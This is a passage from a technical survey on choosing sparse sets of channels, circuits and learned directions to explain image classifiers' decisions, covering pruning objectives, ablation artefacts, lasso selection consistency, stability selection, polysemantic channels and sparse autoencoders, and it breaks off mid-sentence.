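One of their methods deliberately removes only active neurons. It estimates each neuron's effect on the response as activation times gradient, removes the active neuron with the smallest effect, and repeats. An ordinary pruning method would remove silent neurons first, because their estimated effect is zero. This method keeps them, so they can switch on when the removal of other neurons changes their inputs. It still meets the pruning objective, which is only to find a small set that keeps the response close to the original. About 69% of the neurons it selected were silent before pruning.

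That figure shows what the objective permits, since nobody would use such a method to explain a decision. The result for Distillation Guided Routing, the gates that Wang and colleagues train on a single image, is more relevant to actual practice. With gates that start at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the top 10% of neurons had been silent in the intact network. With gates that start at random values between 0 and 1, the selected neurons differed even more from those active in the intact network. According to the paper's poster, the sets chosen by different pruning methods do not overlap, and Khakzar and colleagues conclude from this that many sets satisfy the objective.

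In the four-neuron example, the neurons that remain depend on where the gates start. If all gates start at 1, the penalty first lowers them equally, so the gated values of $p$ and $q$ stay equal, $v$ stays inactive, and the score falls. Only the gates on $p$ and $u$ can raise the score again, so they stay open while the other two close. If the gates instead start at 0.2 for $p$, 0.9 for $q$, 0.3 for $u$ and 0.8 for $v$, the gated value of $q$ exceeds that of $p$ by 0.7, so $v$ is active from the beginning and supplies most of the score. Opening the gate on $p$ would suppress $v$ and lower the score, so training closes that gate and leaves only those on $q$ and $v$ open.

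This supports a defence of the original method that Khakzar and colleagues themselves offer. Gates that start at 1 begin from the intact computation and stay close to its active neurons. The resulting sets also overlap more with sets chosen by contribution than sets from random starts do, which may explain why Wang and colleagues found meaningful patterns in their gates. But the gates stay close to the active neurons because of the starting point and the short training run. The objective is the same for both starts, so a researcher cannot tell from a low loss which kind of set the training has found.

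The error rate could be higher than 8%, because an active neuron can still have no influence on the class, for example if it belongs to a grass channel that later layers ignore. Khakzar and colleagues count neurons rather than channels. An entire channel is silent only if its pattern is absent everywhere in the image, so the percentage of silent channels could be lower than 8%.

A silent channel can still be relevant to a decision. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a silent neuron contributes zero, but their proof represents a missing feature by zero activation, so removing a silent neuron changes nothing. If the baseline is the neuron's average activation instead, its silence can matter. For example, the absence of a beard may be one reason the network chose sheep over goat, and a full account of the decision would then include the silent beard channel. This does not justify the perverse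 method's selections, because they were active in the pruned network and so did not supply evidence through silence.

### Reconstructing the image and selecting by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues also looked at what the selected neurons encode. They froze the network's weights, restricted the network to those neurons, and adjusted an artificial image by gradient descent to produce the strongest response. For a photograph of figs, the unrestricted network produced an image with general features of the class. The network restricted to the neurons active on the photograph produced an image resembling the photograph.

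They then kept only 2% of the neurons. Sets chosen by contribution still produced the figs. Sets from the pruning objective produced images that looked like noise, unless the gates started at 1. A second illustration used a photograph of a bird and examined only the top-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer. The neuron with the largest contribution responded to the bird's eye, and the one chosen with gates starting at 1 responded to feathers. The other pruning methods chose neurons that responded to patterns unrelated to the picture. These are a few examples judged by eye, but they agree with the counts of silent neurons.

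To fix this, the researchers choose neurons by contribution from the start. One version multiplies activation by gradient and needs a single pass through the network. Another uses integrated gradients with 50 steps. Both give every silent neuron a contribution of zero and allow a ranking across layers. The researchers then keep the neurons whose contribution is above a threshold.

In the four-neuron example, activation times gradient selects the right pair. It gives 1 to $p$ and $u$ and 0 to the others, provided the slope of a rectifier at zero counts as zero, as it does in common software. More exact measures would do worse. Removing $p$ leaves the score at 1, so its removal effect is zero. The Shapley value, which averages a neuron's effect over all sets of the other neurons in its layer, gives $p$ and $q$ 0.5 each, because $q$ substitutes for $p$ whenever $p$ is missing. Activation times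 gradient succeeds because it doesn't remove any neurons, so $v$ never becomes active.

To check the selections on real images, Khakzar and colleagues used them to mark important pixels. They kept the unselected neurons at their original values and took the gradient of the response through the selected ones. They then removed pixels, starting with the least important, and plotted how much the output changed. A lower area under this curve is better. On ImageNet, it was 0.010 for both contribution methods, 0.009 for Grad-CAM and 0.041 for integrated gradients applied to pixels. Grad-CAM and the contribution methods also had similar results when the researchers removed the most important pixels and retrained the network.

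This is good evidence for the pixel maps and weaker evidence for the lists of neurons. The unselected neurons keep their original values, so the network's response to the image is the same whichever neurons are selected, and matching that response doesn't test the selection. The researchers also left out maps based on the pruning objective because they held that those sets don't contain the critical information, but including the maps would have tested that claim.

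### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

Most methods in this field find a sparse set by setting the other channels to zero, and most tests of those sets do the same. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, and only this effect shows what the component was for. "Spoofing" inserts false information, which may make the network treat the image like a different one, or may contradict the other components and create a combination that never occurred in training.

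To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\ A \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $M(x;\ A \leftarrow a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at $a$. Holding $A$ at any constant removes as much information about the input as holding it at zero, so any extra damage from using zero must come from spoofing. The researchers measured this in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences whose last word is one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero caused, and 33.0% of the damage that the component's mean caused. Most of the apparent importance under zero-ablation therefore came from the replacement value.

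Yavuz found that setting 12 selected neurons to zero in questions about capital cities reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. The 12 neurons therefore met the usual standard for mattering to the question, but their activations hardly varied between questions, and replacing them with their values from other questions had almost no effect. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that later layers depended on. Similarly, a channel with the same activation on every photograph could pass the zeroing test for "sheep" while carrying no information about sheep. Replacing its activations with those from photographs of other animals would reveal this, but comparing it with random channels would not.

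Image classifiers with rectifiers may be less sensitive to having channels set to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, zeroing a channel was significantly less damaging than replacing its activation with the channel's mean. This is likely because a rectified channel is often zero on ordinary images, so later layers have learned to handle that value. The figures from GPT-2 small therefore can't be applied to VGG16.

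But even when each channel has a value that is common on real images, the combination may never occur on one. The gates of Wang and colleagues keep about 570 of VGG16's 4,224 channels on an average image, so some 3,650 are at zero together. In the small example, $p$ and $q$ could be two wool channels that are equal on every photograph. A value of 0 for $p$ is ordinary on pictures without wool, and a value of 1 for $q$ is ordinary on pictures with it, but no photograph produces both at once, so the second sufficient set exists only in an artificial state.

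Scores therefore depend on the method of removal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score of a well-known language-model circuit changed with the replacement values and with whether the test removed whole components or the connections between them. Some choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The paper argues that the researchers who identified the circuit might have included different connections if they had measured differently.

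It is even possible to manipulate a network's behaviour in such states without changing its normal behaviour. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of text classifiers without changing their predictions or the explanations. This is possible because both scores depend on inputs with parts removed. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.8 on the full text, 0.7 on only the words listed in the explanation, and 0.5 on the remaining words. A modified version that gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0 gets much better scores with the same explanation and the same prediction on the full text. Deliberate manipulation is unlikely in a study of channels, but the example shows that these scores are weak evidence of what a network does with an unaltered image.

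An L1 penalty also shrinks the gates that stay open, and this distortion can accumulate over layers. If every gate in VGG16's 13 convolutional layers were 0.7, and the biases were zero, the last layer's output would be about 1% of its original size. In practice, the fit term pushes gates back up where the shrinkage would spoil the network's output. Resetting the open gates to 1 removes the shrinkage but leaves the closed gates at 0.

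### When a map agrees with people

The main numerical evidence for several methods is that their heatmaps fall on the right object. Khakzar and colleagues object that the network may use features outside the region people marked, in which case the correct explanation gets a low score on a localisation test. If a classifier recognises sheep mostly by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and scores badly, while a map that outlines the animal scores well and hides the classifier's reliance on grass. The test measures how well a map agrees with people about where the object is, which matches faithfulness only when the network uses that same region.

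A map can also match human judgement without depending on what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues cite work showing that several methods, including guided backpropagation, produce the same map when random weights replace the network's learned ones. This adds to the doubts about the $\mu$-lasso's localisation scores on the an8Flower images, because the best scores came from versions of guided backpropagation.

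Randomising the weights is a useful check for this reason. Khakzar and colleagues randomised the weights of ResNet-50 layer by layer, starting with the last, and compared the maps from before and after. Maps from the contribution methods changed, as they should. Passing this check shows only that a map depends on the weights. Methods can also fail it for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and researchers disagree about some results. In *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024) note that earlier studies reported that layer-wise relevance propagation, the method they build on, was insensitive to the weights, but a later study did not confirm this.

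### Explanation quality at different shares kept

That method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the winning class's score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues make the result sparser by removing the least relevant neurons in each layer and redistributing their relevance among the rest. If five neurons have relevances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, pruning 20% of the relevance removes the last three. The simpler of their two variants then rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. Keeping 80% of the relevance here keeps only 40% of the neurons, so the paper's percentages are not shares of channels.

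The network itself stays intact here, so inactive neurons cannot become active. The researchers varied the pruned share from 0 to 95% on VGG16 and ResNet-50. They measured localisation as the share of relevance inside an object's outline, and faithfulness by how fast the class score drops when they alter the most relevant pixels first.

Other researchers have pruned the network and then explained what remained. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, retraining after each round. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that label the objects in a scene and estimate depth or the angles of surfaces. They generated explanations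 with Grad-CAM and tested them by masking image regions in order of importance.

| Study | What the researchers pruned | Share kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues | Relevance in each layer | 80–100% | Localisation rises steeply; faithfulness mostly slightly worse |
| Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues | Relevance in each layer | Much less | Localisation falls again; faithfulness worse still |
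| Suwal and colleagues | Weights | 80–90% | Gradient maps more faithful, best at 80%; learned concepts still coherent |
| Suwal and colleagues | Weights | 30–50% | Integrated gradients most faithful; concepts increasingly mixed |
| Demetriou and colleagues | Individual weights | Down to about 10% | Faithfulness largely stable |
| Demetriou and colleagues | Whole channels | Down to about 10% | Stable at first, with declines at the lowest shares |

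The first study is the most relevant to localisation tests because its two measures move in opposite directions. Light pruning puts more relevance on the object but makes the explanation slightly less faithful. A paper that reported only localisation would have counted this as an improvement. The loss of faithfulness comes mainly from the less important features. For the most relevant pixels, the score drops about as steeply as it does without pruning. A pruned explanation is therefore still useful for seeing the few strongest features, but it omits the weaker part of the computation.

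In Suwal and colleagues' results, the best share of weights to prune depends on the explanation method. Simple gradient maps gain most when 20% of the weights are pruned, and integrated gradients when 50% or more are. In their example class, "parachute", the extracted concepts become less coherent once 30% of the weights are pruned. At 70%, most of them mix parachutes with unrelated textures, text and other structures. So one faithfulness score is highest at a pruning level where the network's internal patterns have become harder to read. However, the researchers judged the concepts by eye. Accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the decline.

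In Demetriou and colleagues' study, channel pruning is closer than weight pruning to the methods described here. For depth, the faithfulness scores stayed stable until about 25% of the network was left. The comparison between weight and channel pruning is less reliable because each method was used on a different network. The faithfulness scores also declined at roughly the points where the networks' performance fell.

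Both studies measure how well a map explains the pruned network, and they support using moderate sparsity in a network intended for deployment. However, they do not show that a pruned network explains the dense network it came from, and retraining weakens that inference.

### Circuits that outscore the full network

Circuits extracted for one class often recognise that class better than the full network does. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) scored each connection in AlexNet by its contribution to a class and removed the lowest-scoring ones, repeating this for all 1,000 classes. They then measured how well each circuit could stand in for the original class output. Circuits reached 85% of the full network's score with a median of 5.0% of the connections, and peaked at 188% with a median of 13.3%.

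*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same pattern as a curve of accuracy against circuit size. Very small circuits omit channels that the class needs, medium-sized ones reach the highest accuracy, and larger ones include competing or spurious features that lower it. The paper treats the peak as an advantage because pruning has removed harmful components, which is a fair conclusion if the goal is a better sheep detector.

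A circuit that scores higher than the full network does not fully explain it, because the two give different answers on some images. If the network recognises 80 of 100 sheep photographs and the circuit recognises 95, the circuit is right on at least 15 that the network got wrong. The network may have got these wrong because a horn channel raised the score for goat. A circuit without that channel can get the photographs right, but it cannot explain the network's mistakes because it leaves out part of the computation that caused them.

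Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, a circuit at its peak accuracy omits much of that process. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) supports this idea. In this follow-up, the researchers pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep them in balance. The new circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. This is a much smaller gain than the earlier circuits showed, although the two studies may not measure accuracy in the same way. The new circuits also kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but 5.2% in the sixth, so the overall percentage doesn't show that almost all the early computation remains.

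The choice of target affects how far a circuit departs from the network. Zhang points out that training on labels rewards a circuit for correcting the network's mistakes. Evaluating on labels has the same bias. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) measures faithfulness by classification accuracy, and reports near-perfect accuracy for class circuits that use fewer than 10% of a vision transformer's connections. If the test images include some that the full network misclassifies, a circuit with near-perfect accuracy disagrees with the network on most of them.

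The most accurate circuit size is therefore the wrong choice for an explanation. In Andrade and colleagues' first study, a typical circuit must match the full network's score at some size between 5.0% and 13.3% of the connections. Even at that size, as with sparse final layers, matching accuracy would not show that the circuit and the full network make the same decisions. Researchers would need to measure how often the two agree on individual images, correct for chance agreement, and include photographs of rival classes.

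## When channels and features do not match one to one

A list of channels that passed every test of faithfulness would still need interpreting, because people want to know which features of the image, such as wool or horns, decided the class. The list shows this directly only if each feature has its own channel and each channel responds to one feature. In trained networks, several channels can carry the same feature, and one channel can respond to several features.

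### Several channels for one feature

Suppose two wool channels have identical activations on every image, and the best fit gives them a total weight of 1. Only the total affects the predictions, so the data can't determine how to split it. The penalties differ in how they treat the possible splits:

| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 |
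| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The L1 penalty is the same for every way of splitting a total weight among identical channels, provided no weight is negative, so all of these splits are equally good solutions. The elastic net adds a squared term, which is smallest for the even split, so it gives identical channels equal weights. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for identical predictors in general.

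With an L1 penalty, the software therefore breaks the tie between duplicate channels. For example, if the method adjusts one weight at a time, with an unpenalised weight of 3.0 and $\lambda = 0.6$, the channel that comes first in the file gets a weight of 2.4. That leaves 0.6 for its duplicate, which soft thresholding reduces to exactly zero. If the two channels were in the opposite order in the file, the other one would appear on the list.

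For channels that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie limit how far apart the elastic net's weights can be. If two standardised channels have weights of the same sign, then

$$|w_i - w_j| \le \frac{\sum_n |y_n|}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the channels, $y_n$ is the centred target for image $n$, and $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the squared term. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the limit by a factor of about three. The drawback is a longer list, on which five channels may stand for only two features.

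Two channels in a frozen network can have identical activations but different outgoing weights. Training gates with a sparse penalty tends to keep the channel with the larger effect on the class score. It may close the gate on the other, even though that channel's response to wool also counted as evidence for the class.

### When an L1 penalty finds the right channels

Correlated channels can also put an irrelevant channel on the list. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, assume that the target is a weighted sum of a few true predictors plus noise, and ask when the lasso will select exactly those predictors, given enough data. The answer is almost exactly when

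$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_1)\,\right| < 1$$

holds for every irrelevant predictor. $C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the true predictors, $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant and the true ones, and $\beta_1$ the true weights. To check the condition for one irrelevant channel, regress its activations on those of the true channels. Then add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a channel with a negative true weight. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the true predictors must not be able to represent an irrelevant one too well.

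Their smallest example has two independent true predictors, and a third that has no effect but is built from the other two:

$$x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e$$

Here $e$ is independent noise. Suppose $x_1$ is a wool channel, $x_2$ a muzzle channel and $x_3$ a grass channel that later layers ignore. If wool and muzzle both count towards the class, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. If one of them counts against it, the total is 0 and the condition holds. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.6$, the weights come out as follows:

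| | Wool | Muzzle | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, condition fails | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| L1 weights | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| True weights, condition holds | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| L1 weights | −1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the failing case, the irrelevant channel, grass, gets the largest weight. One unit of weight on grass can replace two thirds of a unit on each of wool and muzzle, which adds 1 to the sum of absolute weights instead of 1.33. At any $\lambda$ between 2.33 and 3.33, grass is the only channel on the list. Refitting without the penalty would reveal the error at $\lambda = 0.6$, because grass would get a weight of zero, but it can't reveal the error when wool and muzzle are missing from the list.

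The condition is hard to guarantee. Zhao and Yu show that it holds if all correlations are smaller than $1/(2q-1)$ by a fixed margin, where $q$ is the number of true predictors. This bound is 0.11 for five true channels and 0.026 for 20. They also tested random correlation matrices for 256 predictors. The condition held for 19.5% of the matrices when 32 predictors were true, and for none when 64 were. Real channels may not be correlated like random matrices, so these percentages don't apply to networks, but the decline as the number of true predictors grows is discouraging.

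CHIP's random gates help with this problem. CHIP draws the number of open gates uniformly, so any two gates have a correlation of about 1/3, whatever their channels respond to. Zhao and Yu prove that equal positive correlations satisfy the condition for any fixed number of true predictors. On a single image, the lasso could therefore find the right channels given enough trials, if the channels' effects are additive. But pooling many images brings back some of the natural correlation between activations, and the effects are often not additive in VGG16.

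The result also assumes that a small true set of channels exists. ResNet-50 computes each class score from all 2,048 pooled activations, so a regression on that score has no such set to recover. For regressions on the labels, a sparse linear rule may not exist. The condition is still a useful warning that a sparse regression can select a channel because it resembles several others.

### False selections with independent channels

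Removing the correlations doesn't fully solve the problem when data are limited. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, 200 of which each had an effect four times as large as the noise. Ordinary least squares would rank all 200 above the rest with near certainty, but the lasso selected an average of only 32 of them before its first false predictor. By the time it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of its selections were false.

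Su and colleagues attribute this mainly to shrinkage. A true predictor that enters the path early has too small a weight at first, so part of its effect remains unexplained. This remainder behaves like noise, and some of the 800 irrelevant predictors will correlate with it by chance. The problem therefore persists even when the data contain no noise. An L0 penalty avoids it because it does not shrink the selected weights.

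The result applies when the number of true predictors is a fixed share of the total and the number of observations is comparable to the number of predictors. The bird dataset CUB-2011 has 5,994 training images, about three for each of ResNet-50's final channels, so chance selections are a concern. They are much less likely with ImageNet, which has more than 600 images per channel. But more images would not remove the grass channel in the earlier example, because its correlation with wool and muzzle is real.

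### Checking a list by repeated selection

A researcher can find out how much a list of channels depends on the particular images by remaking it many times from different subsets of them. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) draw a random half of the observations, run the lasso on it, and record which predictors get a nonzero weight. They repeat this about 100 times and keep the predictors whose selection frequency exceeds a cutoff, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If they try several penalty strengths, they compare each predictor's highest frequency with the cutoff.

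Under two assumptions, the expected number of false selections $V$ has a limit:

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the cutoff, $p$ is the number of candidates, and $q$ is now the average number of predictors selected per run. For the 512 channels in VGG16's last convolutional layer, a cutoff of 0.9 and an average of 20 selections give a limit of just under one false channel. The formula assumes that the method does at least as well as random guessing and that all irrelevant predictors are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for channels, since some irrelevant channels resemble relevant ones far more than others do.

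Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements each. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and the target. On the ordinary lasso path, only three of the six intact genes stood out, and cross-validation chose a model that included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all intact.

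A further change, the "randomised lasso", recovered all six before any shuffled gene. It raises the penalty on a random selection of predictors in each run. In the grass example, suppose each channel's penalty is equally likely to be normal or five times normal. With a weak overall penalty and plenty of data, wool and muzzle are selected in every run, but grass is selected in only five of the eight possible combinations of penalties, so a cutoff of 0.9 would exclude it. Without the random penalties, grass would be selected on every half of the images and would pass the cutoff, even though it is the wrong channel.

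Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove in a simple setting that the lasso typically selects one of two almost identical predictors, with equal probability for each. If two wool channels each appear in half of the runs, neither passes a cutoff of 0.6, even though every run selected one of them. In one of their simulations, ten good stand-ins for an important hidden variable had lower selection frequencies than many predictors with weaker effects. They propose grouping correlated predictors in advance and counting the runs that select at least one member of the group. With exact duplicates, a solver that always goes through the channels in the same order will select the same one every time, so the list will misleadingly look perfectly stable.

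Few studies of image classifiers report how much their lists change. The closest measurement is the 65% overlap between the masks from two of Zhang's training runs. If the masks were the same size, about 79% of the nodes in each were also in the other. A reader could not tell from a single mask which fifth of its nodes was likely to change.

### Several features in one channel

A polysemantic channel responds to unrelated patterns. It can belong on the list of channels behind a class decision and still mislead readers, because its role in that class may depend on a pattern that is rare among the photographs used to illustrate the channel.

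QPM assigns exactly five of 50 channels to each class, which encourages a single channel to detect several features. On ImageNet, each channel serves about 100 classes on average and has to be active whenever any of them appears. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that it is easier for a channel to learn a few simpler patterns, at least one of which appears in each class, than to recognise 100 classes. In one of their examples, a channel responds to both white seabirds and sparrows.

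This causes interference between classes. Suppose a channel responds to both white plumage and headlights, and is on the lists for both the gull and saloon car classes. A photograph of a gull then raises the car's score by the same amount as the gull's. MonoQPM is meant to remove this effect by splitting each channel into separate concepts after training.

For each channel, Norrenbrock and colleagues take the correctly classified training images from its assigned classes. They describe each image by the share of positions at which each channel in the earlier layers was active. Two images that activate the same final channel for different reasons should differ in this description. Principal component analysis then reduces the description to its main directions of variation, and linear discriminant analysis finds the one direction that best separates the classes, which leaves a single number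 per image.

Next, they look for clusters along this line by fitting mixtures of one, two, three or more bell curves. More curves always allow a closer fit, so they choose the number $m$ that minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

$$(3m - 1)\ln n - 2 \ln L$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the fitted mixture and $n$ is the number of images. Each cluster becomes a concept, and a class keeps a concept if the average probability that the class's images belong to it is high enough. Each ImageNet channel split into 4.93 concepts on average.

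When MonoQPM classifies a new image, it treats a concept as present if the highest-scoring class assigned to the channel has that concept. Classes without the concept lose the channel's contribution, and the top prediction stays the same. MonoQPM therefore infers the concept from the original class scores and does not detect it separately in the image. If QPM misclassifies a car as a gull, MonoQPM explains the decision with the gull's concepts.

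### Evidence that the split is real

Photographs are rarely labelled with the patterns a channel should separate, so Norrenbrock and colleagues combined two datasets, one of 200 bird species and one of 196 car models. Birds and cars should share no visual concepts apart from colour. The test measures how often two classes that share a channel or concept come from the same dataset.

| Network | QPM channels | Simple clustering | MonoQPM concepts |
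|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A channel assigned to equal numbers of birds and cars would score about 0.5, so QPM's channels are thoroughly mixed. MonoQPM separates birds from cars perfectly, using the class labels but no information about which dataset each class belongs to. The simple clustering in the middle column groups classes that have similar weights in the network's original dense final layer.

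Birds and cars are very easy to separate. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared classes among birds alone, using features that people had annotated, such as plumage and beak shape. On ResNet-50, the similarity of classes sharing a concept rose only from 0.64 to 0.70, and a version of the simple clustering that used more groups reached 0.73.

The other test is whether splitting channels improves predictions. Like CHiQPM, MonoQPM can output a set of classes when it is uncertain, and smaller sets are more useful. MonoQPM's sets are only 66% as large as QPM's when both include the right ImageNet class 88% of the time. Each set adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, so its size is sensitive to the small false scores that interference should give unlikely classes.

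The size of the improvement depends on that choice. On a measure that summarises set sizes over all reliability levels, MonoQPM lowers QPM's result from 20.46 to 16.45 with this method, but only from 9.73 to 9.33 when the set contains every class above a probability threshold. The simple clustering reaches 17.03 with the first method, so grouping similar classes accounts for much of the gain. With the threshold, it scores 10.2, which is worse than QPM's 9.73. This suggests that MonoQPM's groups are better than the simple clustering's, but not that they match the network's concepts exactly.

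The number of concepts found in a channel also depends on how the researchers describe the images. Using features from DINOv3, a separate vision network, instead of the classifier's own activity raised the count on the birds from 2.58 to 4.26 concepts per channel, with similar set sizes. On a Swin transformer, which has no rectifiers, MonoQPM's results were mixed. So there is good evidence that these channels combine unrelated patterns, but much weaker evidence for any particular count.

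### Groups of channels that act together

Splitting channels leaves duplicates on the list. Contribution decomposition (CODEC), by Melander and colleagues, uses groups of channels instead of single channels, which can deal with both duplicates and channels that respond to more than one feature. Two wool channels that always act together can belong to one group, and a channel that responds to wool and clouds can belong to two groups.

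The researchers begin with contributions, not activations. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they use integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel in a layer of ResNet-50 added to the score of the predicted class. They add up each channel's contributions over all positions and keep the positive ones. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, then approximates each image's vector of contributions $c$ as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

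$$c \approx D z$$

Each column of $D$ is a mode, a set of non-negative weights that shows which channels tend to contribute together. The vector $z$ gives the strength of each mode on the image, and a threshold sets its small values to zero. There are three times as many modes as channels. On average across layers, the modes account for about 85% of the variation in contributions.

Although training uses no class labels, the modes follow classes more closely than single channels do. However, the contributions concern the class the network predicted, so the data already contain some information about the decision. The ablation tests are stronger evidence. For "black widow", removing the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the two most relevant modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Networks that kept only the selected channels could recognise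 black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network from recognising a class when the groups were based on contributions rather than activations.

CODEC depends less on the L1 penalty than the other methods here. Its sparsity comes mainly from the threshold, and raising the penalty on the modes' strengths from zero to 0.01 had little effect on the results. Changing the random seed also made little difference. However, Melander and colleagues added up all the modes that correlated with each class before comparing runs. The agreement therefore shows that each class's sum is reproducible, but the individual modes could still differ between runs.

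Results were weaker on a vision transformer, where removing an entire block of neurons within a layer typically lowered accuracy by only about 10%, because information can bypass the block. The main analysis also keeps only positive contributions, so it leaves out channels that lowered a class's score. If a beard channel made the network less confident in "sheep", it would not appear in the modes for that decision.

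### Learned directions instead of channels

Sparse autoencoders are more often applied to the activations themselves. They approximate the activations $a$ of a layer as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across channels, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any one image. Training adjusts the directions to reproduce the activations with few of them active at once.

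Suppose wool activates two channels equally, clouds activate only the first, and grass activates only the second. A list of channels would contain two polysemantic entries, each responding to wool and one other pattern. An autoencoder can instead have a separate direction of length one for each of the three patterns. If a photograph of wool gives both channels an activation of 1, the autoencoder can represent it by wool alone, with a strength of 1.41, or by clouds and grass together, with a total strength of 2. An L1 penalty on the strengths therefore favors wool alone.

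In a network with a linear final layer, the directions also divide up the class score:

$$s_c = \text{constant} + \sum_i f_i\,(w_c \cdot d_i) + w_c \cdot (a - \hat a)$$

Here $w_c$ contains the class's original weights, and $\hat a$ is the autoencoder's approximation. A researcher can therefore select directions by their contribution to a class, as with channels, and name the feature instead of the channels that represent it.

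The last term is the part of the score that no direction explains. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that learned directions either play no part in the network's prediction or noticeably reduce its performance when they replace the original activations. In the example, a photograph with clouds and grass but no wool would also give both channels an activation of 1, so the autoencoder would wrongly represent it as wool. Such exact matches are unlikely with hundreds of channels, but the penalty still favours the explanation with the least total activity, whether or not it is correct.

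The directions can also change when an autoencoder is retrained from a different random seed, whereas a given network's channels stay the same. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many features recur across seeds, using autoencoders trained on up to a billion tokens of text. About 64% of the features were stable at a sparsity setting of $k = 64$, about 56% at $k = 128$, and almost none at $k = 256$. Selecting a few directions for a class adds further variation, since a sparse penalty can choose arbitrarily between similar directions.

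Researchers can identify many of the unstable features without retraining. In the same study, six statistics from a single run predicted which features would recur with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature was active. Judging features by whether they look meaningful is less reliable, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that even features that do not recur can have plausible explanations. It also compared autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2 with autoencoders trained on a copy with random weights. Many features recurred for the trained model but few for the random one, so recurrence is at least some evidence that a direction reflects what the network learned.

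## Comparison with other ways of choosing channels

A researcher can also find a short list of channels without a sparse penalty, by scoring every channel and keeping those with the highest scores, or by removing channels one at a time until the network's decision changes. Many of these methods come from pruning, which aims to make a network smaller and faster, and others come from heatmap methods.

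### Scores from weights, activations and labels

The cheapest score is the size of a filter's weights. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, define it as the mean squared weight:

$$\frac{1}{|w|}\sum_i w_i^2$$

Here $|w|$ is the number of weights in the filter. The score uses no images, so it can't be specific to a class. Another score that takes little compute is the mean or standard deviation of the channel's activation over a set of images. If the set contains only sheep photographs, the score reflects how the channel responds to sheep, but a channel that responds to every animal will still rank high.

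The difference in class means corrects for this. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, subtract a neuron's mean activation on the examples outside a class, $N$, from its mean on the examples inside it, $P$:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{n \in P} z_{n,k} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} z_{n,k}$$

Mutual information, which Liang and colleagues used to measure how well training separates classes, is more general. For a label $y$, it is

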